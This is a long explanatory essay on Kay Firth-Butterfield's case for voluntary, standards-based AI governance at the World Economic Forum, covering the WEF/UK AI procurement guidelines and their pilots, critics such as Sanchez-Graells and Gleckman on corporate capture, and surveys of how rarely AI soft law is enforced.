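# Kay Firth-Butterfield on voluntary AI governance at the World Economic Forum: her case, its critics and her later calls for law

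## Her 2018 argument for standards before statutes

Kay Firth-Butterfield is a British barrister who led the World Economic Forum's work on artificial intelligence (AI) from autumn 2017 until April 2023. In Britain she was also a mediator, arbitrator, professor and part-time judge, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. She then moved to the United States and took charge of the ethics advisory panel at Lucid, a Texas start-up with an AI system called Cyc. The OECD's *Kay Firth-Butterfield* profile describes her as the world's first chief AI ethics officer, in 2014. Elektor's *Ethics Advisory Panel Guides AI into the World* reported that the Lucid panel had its own budget and that its chief answered to the chairman of the board rather than to the chief executive. She had therefore already tried to build a check on a company from the inside before she joined the Forum. At the Forum she argued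 that standards, toolkits and trial projects could govern AI faster than statutes could. By January 2026 she was telling a UK parliamentary committee that AI needs legislation and a regulator.

### The Forum and its Centre

The Forum is a not-for-profit foundation in Geneva, founded in 1971 and best known for its annual meeting in Davos. Its stated mission is to improve the state of the world "through public-private cooperation" (World Economic Forum, *Annual Report 2025–2026*, 2026). Most of its money comes from companies. In the year to June 2025, partnership and membership supplied 286.7 million of its 468.5 million Swiss francs in income, or 61% (World Economic Forum, *Annual Report 2024-2025*, 2025). The share was 76% in the year to June 2021, midway through Firth-Butterfield's time there, when the Forum had no income from participation fees. Companies typically pay between about $75,000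 and $758,000 a year, as Lake (2026) reported in *Inside Davos’ pricey power club*, and the Forum had a record 973 partners at its latest count. These figures are a starting point for anyone who suspects the Forum of corporate capture, meaning control of a public decision process by the companies it is supposed to govern.

Firth-Butterfield worked at the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which opened in San Francisco in March 2017. The "fourth industrial revolution" is the Forum's name for the upheaval from AI, robotics, blockchain and similar technologies. The Forum planned an office of 50 to 60 people, according to Fortune's *World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center* (2016). The Forum said in its launch press release, *New Forum Center to Advance Global Cooperation on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), that the Centre would bring businesses, investors,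 regulators, NGOs and academics together and help develop "policy frameworks and norms" for new technologies. The launch panel consisted of the US commerce secretary and executives from Salesforce, Kaiser Permanente and Chevron. The Salesforce executive, Marc Benioff, was also a Forum trustee.

Frameworks of this kind are soft law, meaning rules or expectations that no court or regulator enforces directly, such as principles, standards, guidelines and toolkits. Binding regulation, or hard law, consists of legal duties that a legislature or regulator sets and backs with penalties or court remedies. The Forum writes soft law through multistakeholder governance, in which companies, governments, civil society and academics make rules together, rather than through negotiation between states alone. A project team drafts a framework, a government or company pilots it, and the Forum then offers the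 result to everyone else. When the Forum launched an initiative on "agile governance" in January 2018, it wrote of "a new normal of governance beyond government" (World Economic Forum, *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2018).

Firth-Butterfield was somewhat inconsistent about whether "governance" included regulation. On a podcast from the consultancy BCG, she said she meant it "with a small g", covering everything from social norms to regulation. In another podcast, McKinsey's *Why governments need an AI strategy*, from about 2019, she said, "When I say governance, I don't mean regulation."

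### The Business Insider interview

The fullest early statement of her view is an August 2018 interview in Business Insider, *This former judge is heading the World Economic Forum's approach to AI*. In it, she worried about loan software that would continue American lenders' past refusal to give mortgages to Black applicants, job losses that would come too fast for anyone to adjust, and toys that might record everything a child said, from first words to adulthood.

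Firth-Butterfield said AI was "running fast" and its governance had to keep up. She favoured standards because they can usually be set much faster than laws can be drafted, and they are flexible enough to revise as the technology changes. She thought government purchasing would give companies a reason to follow them, since governments buy so much that the standards they set can influence how companies build AI. (She later put government procurement worldwide at $9.5 trillion a year.) She also suspected that if nobody dealt with AI's harms, people would lose faith in the technology and its benefits would be lost too. She wanted "ethical underpinnings to help the public know that we're doing something safe".

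She said the standards should minimize bias, protect privacy, make clear who is legally accountable when AI does harm, and give citizens enough transparency to understand what an algorithm is doing. But she acknowledged that governments would sometimes need formal regulation, most likely to protect the most vulnerable people, including children, disabled people and the elderly.

According to Business Insider's reporter, Firth-Butterfield thought that governing AI did not have to happen through laws and that standards were the better way to do it. The headline referred to "why she thinks regulation is unlikely", but the article itself does not attribute that prediction to her, so it would be unfair to judge her 2018 position by it.

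In a 2017 article for the *Algorithms* issue of the SciTech Lawyer, an American Bar Association magazine, Firth-Butterfield wrote that regulation "seems necessary to protect the millions of customers" who would buy AI-enabled devices. But she thought that, apart from self-driving vehicles, AI seemed unlikely to reach the federal legislative agenda any time soon, and she expected judges to make most of the law on it. By the summer of 2018 she was presenting standards as the better option in their own right.

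### What she told other interviewers

Her position varies across her other interviews from these years. In February 2018, she presented pilots as a step towards legislation. She said in The Innovator's *Keeping An Eye On AI* that she had joined the Centre because its method of designing rules jointly and then piloting them was "the ideal way to create useful legislation in a partner country".

That September she and Gordon Morrison published *To realise the full potential of AI, we must regulate it differently* (World Economic Forum, 2018). They called for "'virtual' or 'soft' regulation" and warned against "well-meaning but inflexible approaches". They wrote that guidance should keep pace with the technology and differ by sector, since rules for medical systems may not suit entertainment or retail. They hoped strong principles would set off "a race to the top".

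She took this argument furthest in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Business Concerns*, an interview with WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, from around the end of 2018. She said regulation is necessary in some cases, but the best way to succeed is through agile measures: standards, certification, professional oversight, private incentives and industry agreements. She described government purchasing rules as "a softer alternative to regulation", presenting them as a substitute for it rather than a trial of it, and said they were needed because traditional measures were too slow.

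By about early 2020 she had an example of slow law in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in 2018. In Insider Trends' *How the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution is helping invent an ...* she said the Forum did not "necessarily advocate regulation", because what a government sets out to regulate has changed by the time the rules arrive. She called the GDPR seminal, but said the problem was no longer the one its drafters had started with.

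In the same interview she made a second exception, for facial recognition. She recalled a panel at which she and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had both spoken of the need for some form of regulation. Both were concerned about state surveillance. She said Smith also had a commercial worry, that if Microsoft was careful about whom it sold to, companies with lower ethical standards would make the sales instead. Such a race to the bottom is a clear example of how voluntary standards fail, and it could happen with other technologies too.

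### Marchant and the pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the scholarly version of the argument a few months after the Business Insider interview. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, called the gap between fast technology and slow law the "pacing problem". He had other reasons, too, for expecting little binding regulation. AI cuts across industries and agency jurisdictions, and many of its risks, such as biased algorithms and mass unemployment, fall outside any existing agency's remit. Nobody knew how the technology would develop, and competing governments did not want to hold back their own companies. He expected piecemeal rules at best, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and ill-suited response.

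Official bodies took much the same view at the time. As Marchant recounted, the European Commission proposed no new AI regulation in its April 2018 strategy, and a House of Lords report that month concluded that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate "at this stage". The Lords instead recommended a voluntary code, which they said could in time provide the basis for a statute.

Marchant saw advantages in soft law. Organizations can adopt and revise it without formal rulemaking, try several versions at once, and apply it across borders. But he called it "second best" and listed many faults. The "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" don't, companies can use it to make a problem look solved, and the wording is often too vague for anyone to check compliance. His main remedy was indirect enforcement. Insurers could require good AI practice for cover, and funders could require it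 for grants. The US Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that publicly adopts a code and then breaks it. In a negligence case, a company's failure to meet a voluntary standard could count as evidence that it had not taken reasonable care.

Marchant also thought soft law could be a transitional phase that "hardens" into regulation. His example, a California measure expressing support for a set of AI principles, is weak, because it obliges nobody to do anything. He defended soft law as what was available in the meantime, whereas Firth-Butterfield told Business Insider it was the better way.

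### Stopgap or substitute

Her premises make a good case for using soft law first. They make a much weaker one for using it instead of law.

The delay in lawmaking that Firth-Butterfield described comes from the way legislatures work, and a legislature can write a law designed to be revised. Her argument for standards first therefore need not be permanent, although her GDPR remark can be read to mean that every statute will arrive late for as long as AI keeps changing quickly. She knew that laws could be written this way, because in 2017 she had described "adaptive regulation", an idea under discussion at Duke University. Under this approach, legislators pass a rule for one specific technology, then return to it early to see whether it is working. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) later gave governments similar advice, telling them to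 replace "regulate-and-forget" with "adapt-and-learn". A law of that kind goes a good way towards solving the pacing problem and still carries penalties.

Standards can be slow too. The engineering society IEEE launched its AI ethics initiative in 2016, with Firth-Butterfield as a vice-chair, and by Marchant's account it planned to finish its fourteen standards by the end of 2021. Five years is not much faster than a legislature. A late law can also still be useful. In 2017 Firth-Butterfield interpreted the GDPR as letting people demand an explanation of an automated decision that went against them, which would work only if developers made their systems transparent. A year later, transparency was among the things she wanted from standards.

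Government buying power is the best candidate for a permanent arrangement. Governments will keep buying software, and a condition in a purchase contract binds the supplier who signs it, so it already has some of the force of hard law. But it doesn't reach companies that don't sell to the state, such as the biased mortgage lender and the maker of the talking doll on her own list of worries. She told WIPO that purchasing standards could spread to products "sold beyond government", which is plausible, but she gave no example of it happening.

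If anything, the premise about trust favours legislation. Marchant observed that one purpose of regulation is to reassure the public, and that soft law generally does this less well. Similarly, a standard can specify who should be held accountable for a harm, but enforcing that takes a contract, a court or a statute.

Firth-Butterfield's exception for vulnerable people, whom she wanted the law to protect, is hard to keep small. If law is too slow for AI in general, it is also too slow for AI in toys, so her reason for wanting it there must be that children cannot look after themselves and the stakes are high. By 2020 she was saying that consumers in general lack the training to choose what to allow into their homes. Her 2017 article describes a British company that slipped a duty to clean toilets for 1,000 hours into the terms of its free Wi-Fi. Of the thousands of people who logged on, only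 one read the terms. If ordinary customers behave this way, the exception covers nearly everybody.

Finally, the voluntary approach depends on the prospect of law even to get companies to take part. When Insider Trends asked what companies gained from working with the Forum, Firth-Butterfield answered that governments were thinking about AI, and that a company did better to join the conversation than to "have something imposed upon you". That is a good reason to take part for as long as a company believes it might actually face new rules.

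## The tools: public procurement, company boards, toys and facial recognition

The Forum put Firth-Butterfield's idea about government purchasing into practice in a project called Unlocking Public Sector AI, which produced two documents. The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) is for central government departments. The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) is a toolkit for governments anywhere, with longer guidelines, a workbook and case studies. Drafts of the guidelines appeared in September 2019, and the final versions of both documents in June 2020.

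### Who wrote the guidelines

The toolkit has five lead authors, two of them from companies. Gordon Morrison, who had co-written the 2018 article on "soft" regulation with Firth-Butterfield, directed government affairs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for the software company Splunk. Julián Torres Santeli was on secondment from the consultancy Deloitte. The others were Sabine Gerdon, on secondment from the UK government's Office for AI; Eddan Katz of the Forum; and Emilie LeGrand, a student fellow from McGill University. Firth-Butterfield was not a lead author. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines* (2019), Salesforce also helped to design the guidelines over ten months of workshops and interviews.

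The toolkit is fairly open about what companies stood to gain. It says firms are generally wary of stricter purchasing rules, but that "common-sense frameworks" can make governments less reluctant to buy AI and "open new markets for companies". The section on explaining an algorithm's decisions gives Google's model cards, short documents on a model's performance and limits, as an example of the paperwork to ask for. It then describes a Google Cloud product in language close to that of a sales brochure. Google Cloud's head of AI policy is among the contributors thanked at the end. Model cards are useful, and these links to Google don't make the advice bad, but they are awkward in a guide for buyers.

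Civil servants seem to have had more control over the UK text. The Office for AI developed it with the Forum and three government bodies that deal with digital services and purchasing, and it does not advertise anyone's products.

### The UK trial

The World Economic Forum (2020) reported at the launch that the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and the Food Standards Agency had used the guidelines in real purchases. Staff at other bodies, including the Department for Transport and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tried the text in workshops. The Forum said this testing helped the government refine the guidance and write step-by-step documents for departments. NHSX, the health service's technology unit, also took up the guidance.

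The Forum did not say in its announcement what the two buyers bought or which passages changed as a result, so it is hard to judge how much the trial shaped the final text. The Forum's 2019 draft asked bidders for past projects showing their ethical practices, "complete with client references". Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol, objected in *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement* that this would put new companies at a disadvantage. The Forum kept the line in 2020, but the UK's final text asks suppliers for examples without client references. This difference may or may not have come out of the testing.

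The trial was also short. The UK planned to start it in autumn 2019 and published the final guidelines in June 2020. Dubai's electricity and water authority, which tested the same guidelines on a chatbot for its managers, took five months just to go from a business case to a preferred bidder. At that pace, a British department could find out whether its buyers understood the guidelines, but hardly whether the guidelines led to better or fairer software.

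### Sorting benefit claims

Suppose a department wants software to sort benefit claims, so that straightforward claims go through quickly and doubtful ones go to an investigator. The UK guidelines divide the purchase into four stages.

In the planning stage, the department puts together a team that includes buyers, data scientists and benefits specialists. It talks to suppliers and checks whether it has usable data. It also starts an AI impact assessment, which covers the public benefit, the effects on people, bias in the data, unintended consequences and the system's lifetime cost. The assessment includes points at which the department can cancel the project.

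The workbook in *AI Procurement in a Box* adds eight yes-or-no questions about risk. A benefits system is high-risk because it deals with social assistance and uses sensitive personal data. According to the workbook, it is necessary to validate the output when software makes critical decisions about services to citizens. One of its prompts is whether software for unemployment claims could wrongly deny the benefit to eligible people, which is almost exactly this case. The department should write that risk down, get senior managers to sign off the assessment, and ask bidders how they would reduce the risk. It should also consult the people affected, for example through citizen panels.

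Next, the department writes a specification that describes the problem rather than the product it wants, and leaves room for answers that don't involve AI. It also discloses the faults in its data. If investigators have spent years concentrating on certain neighbourhoods, the records will show more fraud there, and software trained on them will send investigators back. Bidders should explain how they would deal with such faults, how their model chooses its variables and where its training data came from. The department can require independent audits, and it should settle who is liable for what. The Forum's workbook also includes a question about whether claimants will be able to appeal against the software's decisions.

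When the bids come in, the department looks for suppliers who test their models under a range of conditions, guard against discrimination and define acceptable performance. To see why that definition matters, suppose hypothetically that the department receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and the software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It catches 1,800 frauds but also flags 4,900 honest people. The supplier can truthfully advertise accuracy of about 95%, yet nearly three-quarters of the people flagged are honest. If the department stops their payments while it investigates, they have to wait for money they are owed.

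The UK guidelines give no figure for acceptable performance. The Forum's version suggests setting minimum standards, with bidders' help if possible. A department without its own experts could therefore end up letting a seller help set the standards for the seller's own product.

After signing the contract, the department should keep testing the model, train its staff, keep logs that an auditor can follow, and plan for the system's retirement. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, a case study in the workbook, bought a system that scores garages by their risk of carrying out Britain's MOT roadworthiness test badly. Examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits fell by half. But the agency had not fully planned how to maintain the system, and had to work out with its suppliers how to build the skills of the team that would do so.

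The guidelines provide for no inspector, reporting duty or penalty, so the department faces no consequences under them if it ignores all of this advice. It must still obey equality, data protection and procurement law, and a claimant or losing bidder could sue under those laws, but not under the guidelines. The department would, however, lose leverage over its supplier. If the contract gives it no right to audit the software or have its staff trained, it will have to bargain for those things later, when the supplier has less reason to agree.

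Bad purchases by public bodies can harm benefit claimants. North Tyneside Council used a system for checking benefit claims that wrongly identified some low-risk claims as high-risk, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024). The council has since stopped using it.

### "Made its way into law"

In a 2024 profile, TIME wrote that Firth-Butterfield's work advising the UK and Brazil on AI "made its way into law", but did not name a law. The procurement guidelines are the obvious candidate, but they are not law in the UK. They are written for readers who already know the procurement rules, and recommend seeking legal advice where appropriate. The law firm Gowling WLG, writing on Mondaq the week after publication, said they "complement but do not replace" existing procurement guidance and regulations.

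The Forum's Brazilian centre ran two pilots in 2021. The São Paulo metro used the guidelines to buy a system for predicting when its tracks would need maintenance, and carried out what the Forum calls Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment. Hospital das Clínicas, the country's largest health complex, used the guidelines while linking more than 60 IT systems. The pilots, and meetings and surveys of local officials and companies, led in March 2022 to a Brazilian guide to buying AI, which the centre had adapted to Brazilian law. So TIME's claim is wrong about the UK guidelines, and the Forum's account of Brazil describes a guide rather than a statute. TIME may have had other advice of hers in mind.

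The evidence that government purchasing would change the wider market was also weak. The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022), with a foreword co-signed by Firth-Butterfield, reported pilots and other uses in the UK, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and India as well as Brazil. But it acknowledged that "more evidence is needed" that buying rules push the industry towards ethical AI. It also noted that governments build much of their AI themselves. Public bodies in Brazil had built at least 33 of the 44 AI tools in use in the country's public sector, and a survey of US federal agencies found that they had built more than half of theirs in-house. Purchasing standards do not apply to those systems unless an agency chooses to use them for its own work. This is a serious gap in the argument from buying power, and the Forum deserves credit for publishing the figures.

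### Buying what you don't understand

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy on public purchasing of AI, including the 2020 guidelines. It concluded that English councils lacked what they needed to buy AI in the public interest. The documents used 14 terms related to fairness and eight related to transparency, some of them interchangeably and many without a clear definition. They contained instructions to consider fairness but little help on when to address it during a purchase, and no clear way to hold suppliers accountable.

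Some of this criticism is unfair to the 2020 guidelines, because the Office for AI wrote them for central departments and said only that other public bodies "may" follow them. The institute also complained that the guidelines do not explicitly recognise that a system's outputs can change as it learns, but they do advise buyers to keep testing a model after it goes live, which is the practical remedy. The stronger criticism is that, with 16 documents in all, a council officer has to work out which one applies and can ignore the voluntary ones without penalty.

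The Food Standards Agency's later work shows how the documents overlap. In a case study from June 2023, the Food Standards Agency described a prototype that predicts which food businesses are most likely to break hygiene rules, so that councils can inspect them first. The agency assessed the tool's risks, its effects on the people concerned and its use of personal data, and kept a human check on every prediction. This is very much what the procurement guidelines recommend, and the agency had been one of the two pilot buyers. Yet it credited its method to a guide from the Alan Turing Institute and did not mention the procurement guidelines at all. (The agency never put the tool into live use, citing "multiple reasons and competing priorities".)

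Sanchez-Graells had been sceptical from the start. He thought the 2019 draft was strong on assessing data before going to market and on keeping the supplier involved after the sale. Elsewhere, he said, it worked as "an issue-spotting instrument" rather than as guidance. For example, departments were asked to explain how people could contest an automated decision, but lawyers were still arguing over what data protection law required, and a buyer drafting a tender was unlikely to settle the question. He recommended that governments gain experience with uses that had little effect on individual rights before moving to sensitive ones, which would have made the benefits system one of the last places to use AI. He also advised other governments to "wait and see" before adopting the guidelines.

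Sanchez-Graells later objected to the whole idea of regulating AI by contract. *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* drew on a report from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators. The report found that some buyers did not understand algorithmic systems and could struggle to notice that a product contained one, especially if the seller didn't mention it. Buyers who don't know they are buying AI will not consult guidelines on how to buy it. Sanchez-Graells called the UK's use of procurement to regulate AI a "failing attempt".

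The best reply is that a statute would have the same problem. Enforcing a law against unfair benefits software still takes somebody who can tell whether the software is unfair, and passing the law would not end a department's shortage of data scientists. Buyers can also get help. The guidelines suggest consulting specialists elsewhere in government and considering independent audits, and the vehicle standards agency had one supplier build its model and another test it. Sanchez-Graells himself had already proposed a specialised government unit and a central register of AI projects in 2019.

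This reply addresses the shortage of knowledge but not the problem of motive. Under the guidelines, the department that wants the software, often to save money, also checks it. An outside regulator would not have that conflict of interest. Sanchez-Graells wanted departments to be required to use his register and his unit, because a department that would rather not be checked will not volunteer.

### The guidelines in 2025 and 2026

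At the 2019 launch, Computer Weekly's *Government launches guidelines for AI procurement* described the guidelines as a "living document" that would change with the technology. In September 2025, the UK Government page for them listed no update since 8 June 2020. The text therefore predates ChatGPT and the generative AI that departments are now buying. This is embarrassing because the main argument for this kind of rule was that people could revise it quickly.

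The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on 24 February 2025, has since replaced the regulations behind some of the purchasing procedures that the guidelines recommend. According to Burges Salmon's *AI Opportunities Action Plan impacts on public procurement*, the Act puts new emphasis on talking to suppliers before a purchase. The guidelines already advised this, and that advice still applies, but buyers can no longer rely on them to choose a procedure.

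Government policy had also moved towards buying faster. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 said the public sector should "rapidly pilot and scale" AI products, as Sanchez-Graells noted in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Departments in a hurry are the most likely to skip an optional impact assessment. In 2026 the Forum's web page on the British trial, *Pilot: UK*, still carried a minister's 2020 appeal for public bodies around the world to adopt the guidelines.

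### Boards, toys and facial recognition

The Forum published *Empowering AI Leadership*, a toolkit that any board of directors could use to understand how its role changes when the company uses AI. In *On Responsible AI* (2021), an interview with the website ODBMS Industry Watch, Firth-Butterfield said the toolkit had been downloaded more than 50,000 times and that many boards had found it useful. Downloads don't show whether boards acted on it, and she neither said how many had nor mentioned any check. When the interviewer asked who had the authority to certify AI, she replied that there was "no way of being certified to certify", a problem she wanted governments to help fix.

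Toys are a harder case for the voluntary approach, because she had said in 2018 that protecting some groups, including children, would probably require formal regulation. At the Forum, she organised a Smart Toy Award to encourage careful use of AI in toys. She told TIME that nobody understood what children were learning from these toys or where their data was going, though she did not want to ban AI from them. An award can recognise careful manufacturers and perhaps help parents choose. But a company that records children carelessly doesn't have to enter, and an award gives nobody the power to inspect its toys or remove them from sale.

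The Forum also ran pilots on facial recognition. By 2020, Firth-Butterfield already accepted that this technology needed some regulation. One problem for a voluntary framework here is what the Ada Lovelace Institute calls "scope creep", when an organisation gets a system for one purpose and then uses it for another. The institute's example is a facial recognition tool later used to read people's emotions. A pilot tests the use that the organisation declares at the start, so the public may never find out that the use has changed unless someone has the right to come back and inspect.

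## The charge that the Forum's model is corporate-led soft law

The main criticism of the Forum's way of making rules predates its work on AI and goes back to the Global Redesign Initiative, which the Forum began in 2009, after the financial crisis, to design a new system of international cooperation. Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, ran it with two colleagues for 18 months. They set up 40 "Global Agenda Councils" of executives, officials, academics, religious leaders and others, whose proposals make up much of the Forum's 600-page report, *Everybody's Business* (2010). Treaties and bodies such as the UN would stay at the core of the new system but would be "not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial, component". Groups of willing companies, governments, charities and universities could take on a global problem without waiting for every state to agree.

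The objections were in print by November 2013, in the Carnegie Council's *Multi-stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism*. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, later set them out at length for the Transnational Institute, an Amsterdam network of activist scholars. In *Multi-stakeholder Governance* (2016), he called the plan "ingenious and disturbing" because it can go ahead one group at a time without approval from any intergovernmental body. He also pointed to a diagram of Schwab's idea of stakeholders, first outlined in 1971, which puts the company in the middle and "government and society" together in one of the surrounding ovals. His points about procedure are stronger than this one, because a management diagram is weak evidence of how the Forum behaves decades later.

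Gleckman criticised the Forum a year before Firth-Butterfield joined it, and he was writing about the UN system rather than AI. She does not appear to have answered the charge of corporate capture directly, though some of what she said and did bears on it. Most of the defence comes from scholars of soft law, several of them at Arizona State University, where Marchant directs a centre on law and innovation. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) credited a grant from the Charles Koch Foundation for the university's project on soft law for AI, and said traditional regulation can hinder innovation. The funding is relevant to a dispute about corporate influence, but it doesn't make the scholarship wrong, and these scholars are frank about soft law's faults.

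### Who chooses the stakeholders

The convener of a multistakeholder group usually picks all of its members, whereas each government in a treaty negotiation picks its own representatives. Gleckman argued that conveners tend to invite people with a stake in the outcome and people likely to agree with the sponsor, which leaves out people the outcome will hurt. The Forum's secretariat chose every member of its Global Agenda Councils, and the councils' agendas were not public. He also asked where the money came from, since wealthier participants will fund the work they want done.

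The Forum's AI Governance Alliance is a good test of this charge. It began in June 2023, two months after Firth-Butterfield left, so it is not her project. The launch announcement (World Economic Forum, 2023) included endorsements from executives at four outside organisations: Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM. The steering committee, which advises on and reviews the alliance's publications, has 15 members, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners*. Ten come from companies, including two from Google. Three are government ministers, from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and two are professors. Nobody on it represents a civil society group or a trade union, although the same page lists civil society among the groups the alliance "unites".

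Companies also have to pay to join. Cathy Li, who led the alliance, told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that a company had to be a Forum member. For most companies, membership costs $75,000 a year or more. But the Forum had also invited more than 30 governments, along with academics and civil society groups. Li said that one white paper had involved more than 110 working-group members from 27 countries and over 700 written comments, so the drafting is much more open than the steering committee.

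In the same interview, Li recommended the alliance to government officials as "a shortcut" for keeping up with new technology. Companies seem likelier to gain influence this way than through any committee vote. An official who relies on the alliance will learn about AI where companies are the paying members, and may later have to regulate some of them.

The alliance has since grown to more than 600 members and dropped "governance" from its name, which is now the AI Global Alliance. The reports that the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* lists for 2026 are mostly about adopting AI, investing in it or reorganising companies around it.

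Firth-Butterfield's own alliance had a broader leadership. She launched the Global AI Action Alliance in January 2021, with more than 100 organisations taking part. According to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*, its steering committee included IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, but also the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, the head of the International Trade Union Confederation. Krishna shared the chair with Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the charitable foundation that funded the alliance with $500,000. Dhar complained that AI technologies were "in too few hands". Cheney (2021), in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*, also quoted Krishna at the launch, warning against regulating with "a blunt hammer" and asking for stricter rules only where the risk was greater.

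This was the closest Firth-Butterfield came to answering the criticism about selection. It is a fairly good answer, since a union leader and two intergovernmental bodies are unlikely to simply agree with IBM. It was also an improvement on the Forum's 2019 Global AI Council, whose co-chairs were both business leaders, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee.

Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, defended bodies of this kind and thought the Forum's council showed "early promise". They argued that treaties bind only states, so the companies that build AI are never party to them, whereas a multistakeholder body can combine public authority with private expertise. They accepted that such bodies risk losing democratic legitimacy, and wanted them to publish how they make decisions, who votes and what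 was discussed beforehand. Their best example is an international council that has brought drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies together since 1990 to harmonise the testing of medicines. But the regulators on that council already had legal power over the companies, and the Forum's alliance has no comparable regulator on its steering committee.

Government-run processes can be just as selective. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the summits from Bletchley in 2023 to New Delhi in February 2026. It described a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but largely exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. In New Delhi, these groups could not attend on the day the prime minister addressed heads of state and senior executives. Brookings' *What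 got lost in the global AI summit circuit* made the same complaint.

So handing the job back to states would not by itself fix the selection problem. Unlike Gleckman, Hickok and colleagues want more multistakeholder work, with civil society helping to write the agenda. Two of the four work for the Global Network Initiative, which itself brings technology companies and human rights groups together. Their evidence supports the complaint about who gets invited and who sets the terms, but it doesn't support excluding companies altogether.

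### Whether voluntary schemes displace law

Gleckman also worried that voluntary groups would take over work that belongs to governments. Participants can join and leave as they please, and nobody has to pay for what the group decides. The most concrete example appears alongside his chapter, in a case study of food policy by Flavio Valente, a right-to-food campaigner. Valente described how the World Bank, UNICEF and rich governments withdrew from the UN's nutrition committee, while a multistakeholder initiative with 123 business members became powerful. He called this "corporate capture". He was a committed opponent of the initiative, but if his account is right, an intergovernmental body lost ground to a voluntary one.

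Gleckman (2023), in *Multistakeholderism*, applied the argument to developing countries. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing states, published the paper with the Transnational Institute, but a notice in it says that the views are the author's own. He thought that multistakeholder groups erode poorer states' sovereignty and hand global governance to outsiders. He also thought that they weaken accountability, because a company can leave a failed project while a UN partner takes the blame. In his view, they shift responsibility for carrying out promises from rich governments to companies based in rich countries, and limit policies to those that can earn a commercial return. He also objected to calling both governments and corporations "stakeholders", because the word makes them sound like equals.

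This is a serious loss for small states, which have the same vote as large ones in many UN bodies but get whatever place the convener offers in a multistakeholder group.

AI governance only partly fits this picture. Soft law on AI does come mainly from rich places. About 54% of the programmes in Arizona State's survey originated in the United States, Europe or international organisations. But Johnson and Bowman pointed out that poorer countries are also largely missing from intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD. Rwanda's minister, who sits on the steering committee of the Forum's alliance, said her country took part so that the region would not have to "play catch up".

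Within countries, there is better evidence that companies hoped to displace law. The primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) observes that many organisations used their own guidance on AI to argue against legislation. Supporters of soft law come close to conceding the point. The Arizona State project's article *Soft law 2.0* lists avoiding "inflexible hard law requirements" among the reasons companies comply, and gives the example of video game publishers who created age ratings to prevent government regulation. Firth-Butterfield appealed to the same motive when she told companies it was better to join in than to have rules imposed on them, and a company that takes part for that reason hopes to displace law.

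Defenders answer that there is often no law to displace. Johnson and Bowman noted that the United States, Canada and Australia had not ratified the main treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalled people insisting 15 years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. His example could equally count against him, because voluntary schemes may be part of why Congress felt no need to act. Firth-Butterfield's position had moved by then. She had once described purchasing rules as an alternative to regulation, but in *On Responsible AI* she said AI needed "all types of governance", from norms to regulation, depending on the risk.

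Later events partly support both sides. The EU did legislate, though its AI Act took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, whose principles are soft law. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, so governments have not simply left AI governance to the Forum. But as *Regulatory Markets* (2023) recounts, Gutierrez and Marchant predicted in 2021 that soft law would dominate AI governance for the foreseeable future, and they were largely right. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that soft law was still "the hardest working tier".

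Soft law, then, does not seem to stop a government that is determined to legislate, but it is more useful to one that isn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the uses of soft law a venue where a state that will not legislate "can appear to govern".

### How many programmes have any enforcement

The best numbers on enforcement come from supporters of soft law. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant summarised their survey in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Their scoping review, a broad search meant to map a field, found 634 programmes that fitted the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance of AI and had been published by the end of 2019. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019. More than half were recommendations or strategies, and a quarter were statements of principle. Only 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes.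 Governments alone had created 36%, so soft law is not always industry regulating itself.

About 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, and that figure overstates how many had real enforcement. Besides third-party checks, it counts staff training, internal committees and the appointment of a "champion" inside the company, none of which penalises a company for breaking its word. The Forum's procurement guidelines came out in 2020, too late for the survey, but they might well have counted among the 30% because they recommend training and internal checks, even though nobody enforces them.

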